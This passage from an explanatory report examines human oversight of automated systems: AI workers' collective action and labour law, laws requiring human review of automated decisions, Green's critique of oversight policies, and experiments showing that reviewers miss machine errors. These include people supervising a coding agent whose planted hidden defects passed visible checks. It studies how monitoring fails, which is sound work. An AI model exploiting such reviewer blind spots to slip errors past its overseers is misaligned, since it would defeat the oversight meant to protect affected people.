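Other AI workers have acted together without seeking recognition. In July 2026, more than a thousand of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* quotes it. The letter did not commit any company to using these tools to slow down.

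The letter also differed from a union demand because its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Their names probably gave the letter more weight in Washington and made it safer for junior staff to sign. But workers can't easily use a letter to put pressure on an employer who has also signed it.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff resembles a union, but it has no legal right to make a company negotiate. The Irish Times describes it as an effort by AI researchers to create stronger safeguards and help workers act collectively. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, it began as an informal project and by late 2026 was supporting employees who wanted to organise. It has not publicly claimed to have changed how a company runs a model.

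Pressure from groups like these can still bring results. In May 2026, Meta's staff began a petition against a programme that recorded their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI models. More than 1,600 signed, and in June Meta said employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, Bansal (2026) presents this as a sign the protest had some effect. The concession was small, but it changed a running system in about a month, much faster than a first union agreement could have.

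A company can easily ignore an informal group, as Oracle did with workers it had laid off. More than 600 of them signed a joint letter asking for better severance. Bansal reports that Oracle told them it would accept only individual letters, and that nothing happened when they sent those.

### Do scarce researchers have unusual bargaining power?

Astral Codex Ten argues that AI researchers don't need most of the structure of a traditional union. Companies can usually replace strikers, but there are few top AI researchers, and some are worth tens of millions of dollars to their employers. If a dozen threatened to leave, the company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it. The blog argues that two colleagues are enough to start, because American law already protects them from dismissal for many kinds of joint action over working conditions.

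The strongest precedent is at OpenAI, where more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He was back as chief executive within days. Google also once gave way to staff protests and withdrew from Project Maven, an American military project. Steinhorn reports that managers at DeepMind worry so much about losing researchers that there have been no layoffs for years.

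In each case, though, something besides scarcity also helped or hindered the staff. OpenAI's employees had a job offer from Microsoft, and they wanted the same thing as the company's investors. A safety researcher who asks to delay a release would be opposing those investors. Maven continued without Google, and Computer Weekly mentions reports that the American military has used it to choose targets in the Iran war. Workers with scarce skills can withhold their labour from a project, but that won't stop it if another company has enough people with the same skills.

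More recent results are modest. Over 600 Google employees opposed an agreement that lets the American military use the company's AI for classified work, but Google signed it anyway. DeepMind has been more flexible about its employment contracts, where changes cost it much less than giving up a military customer would. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work, revealed that the contracts barred staff for life from criticising DeepMind. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking to amend this clause in existing contracts as well.

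#### Few members and many disagreements

Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% across other industries. She attributes the gap partly to high pay and stock options. A small group of researchers can still threaten to leave, but low membership means that few have organising experience or the support of a strike fund and lawyers.

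Scarcity also protects only some of the people who oversee AI. Bansal reports that technology companies have laid off close to 400,000 workers since 2025. A Google engineer in the Alphabet Workers Union told her that conversations about organising had doubled in a year, but that colleagues were more anxious because fewer other jobs were available. Their fear may help a union recruit, but it makes a threat to resign less convincing.

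The researchers also don't all want the same thing. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* recounts that Liguori told The Intercept DeepMind's staff broadly agreed on limits for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but military use in general was much more controversial. If only half of a specialist team walks out, the other half may be able to keep the project going.

#### What American law protects

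Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that this can include political advocacy if it relates to their interests as employees. A request for more safety staff or better whistleblower protection would have a good chance of qualifying, while a protest about what a customer does with the finished model would be less likely to qualify.

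The form of a protest also matters. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 28 workers after sit-ins at its offices against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. A campaign group put the total at about 50 after further dismissals. Google said the workers had disrupted work and made colleagues feel unsafe. The workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, but HR NEWS found no published outcome more than two years later. A researcher in a similar position would need savings or another job while waiting for an outcome.

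Astral Codex Ten acknowledges further limits. Workers who strike over something unrelated to working conditions lose their protection from dismissal, and even during a lawful strike over pay, a company may hire permanent replacements. The Act also excludes supervisors, which could leave out some of the senior researchers who would be hardest to replace. The blog argues that dismissing famous researchers would be so costly and embarrassing that they hardly need the law. That may be true of a dozen famous researchers acting together, but it offers little protection to an ordinary engineer who joins them.

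The blog's most ambitious proposal is for staff at rival companies to agree on shared limits. If OpenAI's researchers refused to build a model whose reasoning was hard to monitor, Altman could object that Anthropic would build it first. The researchers could then ask their counterparts at Anthropic to refuse as well. Antitrust law makes it risky for the companies themselves to agree on such a limit but treats unions more leniently. The blog concedes, though, that its example may be on the border of legality, particularly if the companies appeared to be using their staff to make a deal for them. Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model.

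#### Researchers whom AI might replace

Researchers may also lose their bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems able to improve themselves could start making researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, and DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union before companies can say that researchers are replaceable. The date is a guess, but the loss of bargaining power is easier to predict. During a strike, a company can continue any task that an agent can do without help, and the strike would give the company another reason to automate.

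For now, researchers' scarcity seems useful for winning demands that a company can meet at moderate cost, such as more safety staff, fairer contracts, or access for outside evaluators it has already promised to admit. It has not been enough to make Google give up a military contract. Researchers have good reason to seek a written agreement while companies still struggle to replace them, because the agreement would outlast that advantage.

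### Staffing, time and protection for a real-time check

A union is slow to deal with a single fault, but an agreement it has already won can affect every decision the system makes. The claims system in the earlier example refuses 120 claims an hour. If each refusal takes five minutes to read, ten examiners can read them all before the office posts them. A clause that promised only human review would let the insurer give all 120 files to one examiner, who would have 30 seconds for each. The agreement therefore has to set the number of reviewers or the minimum time per file, and preferably both.

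An agreement also needs a rule for days when staff are absent. If two of the ten examiners are ill, the other eight can read 96 refusals an hour, and the remaining 24 should wait. Otherwise the office will be tempted to send those out unread or ask everyone to read faster. An engineer who needs ten minutes to check a change could review only six of the 20 changes that an AI agent makes in an hour. An agreement could therefore limit the agent's pace to what the engineers on duty can check.

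American unions can usually insist on bargaining over workload, and some nurses already have enforceable staffing levels. A union at DeepMind would find this harder, because British law would not force Google to discuss how many people check a model or how long they take.

The same agreement can protect people who object. The employer could promise not to count overrides against an examiner's targets and not to punish an override made in good faith, even if it turns out to be wrong. A grievance over a broken promise may take a year, but the prospect of losing it can discourage managers from breaking the promise. However, agreements often deny new staff access to the grievance procedure during probation, and they rarely cover agency workers. If an insurer fills its review team with probationary staff or agency workers, its examiners can override the software but have little protection if they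 do.

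## Rules that require a human to review automated decisions

A union can bargain for human review only where it has members and an employer that will negotiate. Several laws require human review whether or not the workplace has a union. Lawmakers wrote them mainly to protect the borrower, driver or patient whom a decision affects, and most do not protect the worker who reviews it.

| Rule | When a person reviews | What the reviewer must be able to do | Express protection for the reviewer |
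|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, or afterwards if the affected person asks | Change the decision | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | While the system is in use | Understand, override and stop the system | None |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Before a platform suspends or dismisses someone, and afterwards on request | Override automated decisions | Against dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
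| California SB 947 (from July 2027) | Before the employer announces a penalty or dismissal | Check the output against evidence and reject it | None for the review itself |
| Washington SB 5395 | Before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary | Assess the individual patient's case | None |

### GDPR Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can give their view, contest the result and demand that a human look at the decision. The organisation normally has one month to answer,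 which it can extend to three for complex requests.

An organisation can therefore involve a person before the decision is made, so that it is no longer solely automated, or offer a review afterwards. That review corrects the decision about one person, but Article 22 does not require anyone to look for the same error in other people's files.

Guidance from European data protection authorities, quoted by Green, requires human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". An insurer could not meet this requirement by paying a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant information.

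In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another way to avoid Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise the applicant could get no explanation from either company, since the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA claimed it hadn't made a decision.

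The same reasoning could apply to a software supplier that scores insurance claims for an insurer whose examiners nearly always follow the score. But it is hard to tell from the agreement rate how much examiners rely on it, although Green notes that some official guidance treats agreeing too often as a sign that the decision is really automated. In the earlier claims example, one refusal in ten is wrong, so an examiner who never made a mistake would still confirm nine out of ten. A thousand confirmations in a row would give more reason to suspect that the examiner was relying on the software.

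#### Uber's human reviewers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts, which its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber argued that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases and made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that the team's involvement was much more than a purely symbolic act. The drivers had been given no chance to put their side to the team.

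After this ruling, a company that relies on human review needs evidence of it, such as records of which files a reviewer opened and how often reviewers rejected the software's suggestion. These records help drivers, but they also give managers a detailed view of each reviewer's work, so a works council may want to restrict them.

The case also took about two and a half years from the drivers' lawsuit to the appeal ruling, and regulators have been slower. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The inquiry began with a 2020 complaint by a French human rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, or in temporary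 and permanent deactivations for low ratings.

Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. In Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says its policies include human review, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. A fine of this size gives other companies a strong reason to employ reviewers, but it came years too late to restore a suspended driver's income.

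### The EU AI Act

The AI Act goes into more detail about the overseer, but only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, score creditworthiness, or help employers recruit, monitor and dismiss staff. The Act would therefore usually cover an examiner at a benefit agency, but it might not cover one at a private insurer, because it lists pricing life and health insurance but not handling claims. A typical programming agent isn't on the list either.

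Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that overseers can do the following, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

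Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An overseer needs both the working control that the first article provides and the permission to use it that Article 26 provides.

But the Act generally doesn't require a person to check each decision before it takes effect. An agency could send refusals automatically while an overseer watches for unusual patterns, if this oversight suits the risk and the GDPR allows it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

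The Act also doesn't specify how much authority an examiner needs, such as whether they may stop the system without asking a manager. Nor does it specify how many decisions one person can oversee or how long each should take. Making overseers aware of automation bias, as the Act requires, may not reduce it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

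Neither article forbids an employer to punish an overseer for overriding the system too often. The whistleblower protection in Article 87 helps somewhat, but indirectly. Once the duties apply, an examiner could report that the agency had named her an overseer without giving her the authority Article 26 requires, and the agency couldn't lawfully punish her for that report. The Act wouldn't similarly protect her for the overrides themselves.

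These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Until then, a benefit claimant in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law for human review.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers. Unlike the GDPR and the AI Act, it also expressly protects the people who oversee the software.

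Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. They need the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing it. If an overseer reinstates a driver against the software's recommendation and her manager marks her down for it, she would have legal grounds to challenge the manager, but she might have to prove that the override was the reason.

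Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or make any other decision that does similar harm. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If it shows that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which may mean changing the system or stopping its use.

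Article 11 gives the affected worker a faster route. A courier whose account is suspended would go through these steps:

1. The platform gives written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect.
2. The courier can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the competence, training and authority to deal with the matter.
3. If the courier asks for a review, the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks.
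4. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of adopting it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible.

The two deadlines may conflict. Suppose a courier asks for a review ten days after the suspension. The platform must reply by day 24, but if the correction period runs from the suspension, it ended on day 14. National laws or courts may have to settle this. Even so, two weeks is much shorter than the three months a whistleblower may wait for feedback. Article 11 also requires the platform to take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, so one courier's successful complaint could help others.

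Evidence from outside the EU suggests that reviews can correct many wrongful suspensions. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared. The answers were self-reported, and people who have had trouble with a platform may be more likely to answer a survey about it, so the share among all platform workers could be lower.

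Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and only four of the 27 did so in time: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reported the count the next day. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three on 1 December, leaving out Lithuania. Some other countries had part of the rules in place. Malta and Cyprus, for instance, already had laws giving platform workers employment status, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026).

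Germany had not published a draft law by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The European Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for transposing the Whistleblower Directive late. Until a country transposes a directive, workers generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. So in most of the EU, people who oversee a platform's automated systems still have no protection under Article 10.

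### California's law on automated dismissals

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. He had vetoed a broader bill the year before, partly because he thought it burdened businesses that used harmless tools, according to HR Dive.

The new law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies primarily on the system, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision.

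The employer must give the employee a written notice with the decision, stating that it relied primarily on software and that a human checked the result, and naming a contact who can provide more information. The employee can also ask for a description of their own data that the system used. In a legal dispute, once somebody shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. This helps workers, who rarely have access to the software.

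The standard for the review is weak, though, because the reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the output. Suppose warehouse software recommends dismissing a packer because a broken scanner missed half her parcels. A reviewer who checks the recommendation against the scanner's records will find that they match. The UPS clause on GPS data is stronger, because it requires evidence beyond the machine's own record. An earlier version of the California bill would have required the reviewer to investigate, as a summary from the California Legislature shows, but the final text dropped this requirement.

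SB 947 forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under the law, report a violation or help to enforce it. A human resources officer who refuses to corroborate a dismissal might argue that she was helping to enforce the law, but the text doesn't mention her situation, which makes her harder to protect. The penalty of $500 per violation is small for a large company, although employees can also seek damages.

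The law could help overseers in another way, because employers may also use software to evaluate them. If a program recommends dismissing a claims examiner for overriding too many refusals, her employer must have a person check that recommendation. The reviewer would have to read the claims to find out whether she was right, because a count of her overrides would show only that she made them.

### Washington's law on medical refusals

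Washington State's law covers prior authorisation, the approval an insurer must give before some treatments. Since 11 June 2026, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may refuse a request as not medically necessary. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) requires that person to consider the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and own clinician's recommendation. Software may approve requests without human review.

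This puts the check where a mistake harms the patient most. It also means the software can't refuse a request on medical grounds when no clinician is available, so the request waits or is approved. The insurer has three calendar days, excluding holidays, to decide an electronic request, or one day if the case is urgent. An insurer with too few clinicians could meet these deadlines by approving more requests automatically. It could also push its clinicians to refuse faster, because the law sets no minimum review time.

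The protection is weaker when an insurer delays or changes treatment without refusing it. The insurer is then barred only from using AI as the "sole means" of doing so. This wording resembles the GDPR's and raises the same question of whether token human involvement is enough to comply.

A refusal must state the credentials and specialties of the clinician who oversaw it. Patients can then see, for instance, that a dermatologist turned down their heart operation. Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) says the bill's sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, wanted physicians to make refusals because they have taken an oath to do no harm. The reviewer's licence carries professional duties that an ordinary claims examiner doesn't have, but the law doesn't prohibit insurers from penalising a clinician who approves too much.

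Other states have similar rules. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, from Becker's Payer Issues, lists a law that requires reviewers to use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on any other source.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

All these laws assume that a person with the right powers will catch at least some of the software's errors. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that most human oversight policies rest on this assumption without evidence.

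He collected 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. They comprised 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk-assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare. He then grouped them by their central principle:

- 20 restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as the GDPR does;
- 14 emphasise that a human must keep discretion over the decision;
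- 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful".

All ten documents on risk-assessment tools fall into the group about discretion. Some came from the tools' developers, who had an interest in reassuring the public that a judge or social worker could always disagree.

#### His two objections

Green's main objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. He cites experiments in which people often followed bad algorithmic advice and overrode good advice. He also sees a problem in the task itself, because agencies typically adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then expect the same staff to judge its predictions. Policies also call for consistency from the algorithm and flexibility from the human, without explaining which should prevail when they conflict.

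In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to be arrested again, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to give it to the judge.

This objection is strongest when the human and the algorithm make the same prediction from the same facts, and weaker when the human has information that the software lacks. An examiner who reads a handwritten medical letter can notice that it answers the question on which the software based its refusal, even if she is no better than the software at predicting claims in general. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of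 the tool's errors.

His other objection is that human oversight makes bad systems easier to defend. A policymaker who wouldn't let a faulty algorithm decide alone may accept it once a human has the final word, even if that human can't correct it. If something goes wrong, the human gets the blame. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" rather than the technology, and the detective and commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

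Overseers face a serious risk because an employer can give an examiner 30 seconds per file, record her name next to each decision, and later hold her responsible for the errors she missed.

Green's survey covers the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, not the final law. The final Act addresses some of his complaints, for example by requiring overseers to have competence, training and authority. But it still doesn't require a benefit agency to prove that its overseers catch errors. Public bodies will have to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. This assessment must describe the human oversight, which is easier than showing that it works.

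#### His proposal

Green wants institutions to justify in two stages both the algorithm and its human oversight before they start using them. He doesn't want to remove people from decisions.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report that answers two questions. One is whether to use an algorithm for this decision at all. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by police. For others, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make routine decisions largely alone. Humans should decide alone if a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. In cases between these two, the agency should keep human decision-making unless research shows that the algorithm improves it.

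The agency also has to test how people and the algorithm will work together, first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the staff who will do the job. It should adopt the system only if the staff can perform the planned oversight, and it should keep monitoring them afterwards.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether to approve the system. Green uses Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model for local government. City departments there need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

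A claims office could run a simple version of the staff test by giving its examiners 200 old refusals, 20 of them known to be wrong, and allowing five minutes for each. If the examiners find only eight of the 20, the planned review would miss 60% of wrong refusals. In the running example, with 12 wrong refusals an hour, about seven an hour would still go out. The office could then improve the software, give examiners more time, or drop the plan.

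Prior approval might also have prevented some of the harm from Robodebt. Lawyers and welfare groups could have read a public report and objected before the government sent any debt notices, although the officials who toned down an early legal warning might have softened the report too.

The proposal has drawbacks. A council or legislature can't examine every spreadsheet, so somebody has to decide which systems are important enough to review, and an agency might describe a risky one as routine. Public review also suits governments better than private insurers or AI companies, whose systems may change every few weeks. Even after an agency has approval, someone must still be able to notice new faults.

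### What review rules still achieve

Supporters of review rules can accept much of Green's evidence and still want to keep the rules, because human review has purposes besides catching errors. It helps establish who is accountable, gives people a way to appeal, and keeps workers with relevant knowledge in their jobs.

There is a good case that human review improves accountability if the organisation remains responsible for the decisions. The Amsterdam court required Uber to show what a team in Kraków did, because the team's existence was not enough. California's law similarly requires the employer to prove that it followed the rules. A rule that only put a clerk's name on each decision would instead make the clerk the scapegoat Green describes.

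Appeals can correct errors that routine review misses, because the affected person often has information that the first reviewer lacked. A courier knows why she took a detour, and a claimant can explain a gap in her income. But as Green points out, appeals help only people who know their rights and have the time to use them. An appeal may also succeed too late to prevent harm. A courier who gets her account back after two weeks may already have missed a rent payment, so appeals work better if the platform also has to pay compensation or delay the penalty.

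Review rules can also preserve jobs, though how many depends on their wording. In the earlier example, a law that required a full reading of every refusal would keep ten examiners at work, while a law that required only some human involvement might keep one. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, its author wanted AI to remain "a tool controlled by humans". The law secures a role for whoever checks a dismissal, but it doesn't stop an employer from replacing workers with software.

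The office also needs experienced staff who can decide claims if the software fails or an update makes it worse. A test of individual decisions might not measure this benefit. Their skills may fade if they spend all day confirming the software's answers, so the office would have to give them some claims to decide from scratch.

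## How well people detect a machine's errors

A reviewer with the authority to change a decision still has to notice that it is wrong. In recent experiments, people who checked an automated system's work missed most of its errors on some tasks and caught most of them on others. The share of errors that reviewers catch depends largely on how common the errors are and whether the reviewers have anything to compare the output with.

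### Why reviewers miss errors

During the Second World War, British radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force and published his results in 1948. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in regular steps, and to report the rare times it jumped two steps at once. In a two-hour session, they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter after that.

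This loss of attention mainly affects workers who watch a system and wait for something to go wrong, such as an engineer who follows an AI agent's log all afternoon. A claims examiner who decides one file after another is less prone to it, though she may tire for other reasons.

Automation bias can mislead even an alert worker. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task. Those with a computer aid that was usually right did worse at monitoring than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, which psychologists call errors of omission. A nurse makes the same kind of error when she overlooks a deteriorating patient because no alarm has sounded. Participants with the aid also made errors of commission, following a wrong recommendation even though reliable instruments contradicted it. An examiner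 does this when she confirms a wrong refusal despite having the medical letter in front of her.

Skitka and colleagues thought that automated cues discourage people from looking for other information or using all the information they have, according to a passage quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and explained that people with several tasks shift their attention away from the one the machine seems to be handling well. Both experts and beginners did this, and simple practice didn't stop it.

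Rare errors are also easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. So as an automated system improves, reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, even though fewer errors get through in total.

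### Hits, false alarms and the decision threshold

Two rates describe how well a reviewer detects errors. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs she challenges, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she challenges. Both depend on her decision threshold, which is how suspicious an output has to look before she challenges it.

Suppose a claims system makes 1,000 decisions, and 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones.

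- Errors caught: 70% of 20 = 14, so she misses 6.
- False objections: 5% of 980 = 49.
- Share of objections that are right: 14 ÷ (14 + 49) = 22%.

The reviewer accepts 95% of the machine's correct decisions, but nearly four out of five of her objections are mistaken because the machine makes far more correct decisions than errors.

Most of her 63 objections turn out to be unfounded, but they are still a very good guide to where the errors are. A decision she challenges has a 22% chance of being wrong, while one she lets through has a chance of about 0.6% (6 in 937). After seeing so many unfounded objections, her manager may start to treat the next one as a nuisance, which would be a mistake.

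A reviewer soon hears about it when she objects to a correct decision, but when she misses an error, she may hear nothing unless the claimant appeals. This feedback gives her good reason to conclude that she objects too often, and to object only when she is more certain.

Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that these terms come from, makes it possible to estimate what this costs. In its simplest form, it assumes that suspicion follows a normal distribution for correct outputs and another, with a higher average, for wrong ones. The distance between the two averages measures the reviewer's skill:

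d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the average. For this reviewer, d′ is 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.17. If her skill stays the same and only her threshold moves, the results change as follows:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | False objections | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
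| Low | 20% | 91% | 18 | 2 | 196 | 8% |
| Medium | 5% | 70% | 14 | 6 | 49 | 22% |
| High | 1% | 44% | 9 | 11 | 10 | 47% |

With the high threshold, almost half of her objections are right, so she looks much more reliable to her manager, but she misses 11 errors instead of six. Rarity seems to have a similar effect. In a 2007 follow-up to their luggage result, Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers who rarely saw a target had raised their threshold but not become less skilled.

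The best threshold depends on what happens after an objection. If the reviewer's objection overrides the decision at once, the medium threshold leaves 55 wrong decisions, made up of six software errors she missed and 49 correct decisions she overturned. The software alone made 20 errors. Gaube and colleagues therefore want the most demanding form of oversight to reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI. If an objection instead sends the file to a colleague for a second reading, a false alarm takes up only the colleague's time, and a low threshold makes more sense. The office might also accept more false alarms if refusing a valid claim is worse than paying an invalid one.

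Sorting the files first also makes a reviewer's objections more likely to be right. In the report's running example, the system refuses a fifth of claims, and all its errors are wrong refusals. A reviewer who reads only the 200 refusals, with the same detection and false-objection rates, still catches 14 errors but raises only nine false objections. About 61% of her objections are right.

### Experiments with doctors

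*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

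Doctors who received AI recommendations with errors added in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose recommendations had no added errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Since the scores also cover the three cases with sound advice, the effect on the three with errors was probably larger than 14 points.

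The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. It compared flawed recommendations only with good ones, so it doesn't show that bad advice is worse than no advice. Other research suggests that it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below its starting level. Correct recommendations helped a great deal, which is why people keep consulting these systems.

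The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found a much steeper drop among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

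The initial run of correct suggestions may have mattered, although the experiment did not test its effect separately. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that systems that gave people direct answers led them to rely on those systems more over time. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, those people were less able to detect even obvious errors.

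### An experiment with a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 36 people who could program in Python and who supervised a coding agent through six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that failed a visible check in another two, and code that passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the remaining two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

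They readily identified the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. A manager would have learned very little by asking them whether the code was ready.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond the compulsory test, but often in ways poorly suited to finding the error. One task required the agent to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the total should be zero.

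In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of these, they didn't recognise what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Two participants succeeded in other ways, through generic checks or direct inspection of the code.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so it is unclear how many more defects participants would have found if they had spent five more minutes on the other tasks. Success also depended on the type of defect. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest one, so no single rate describes how well people supervise coding agents.

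### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

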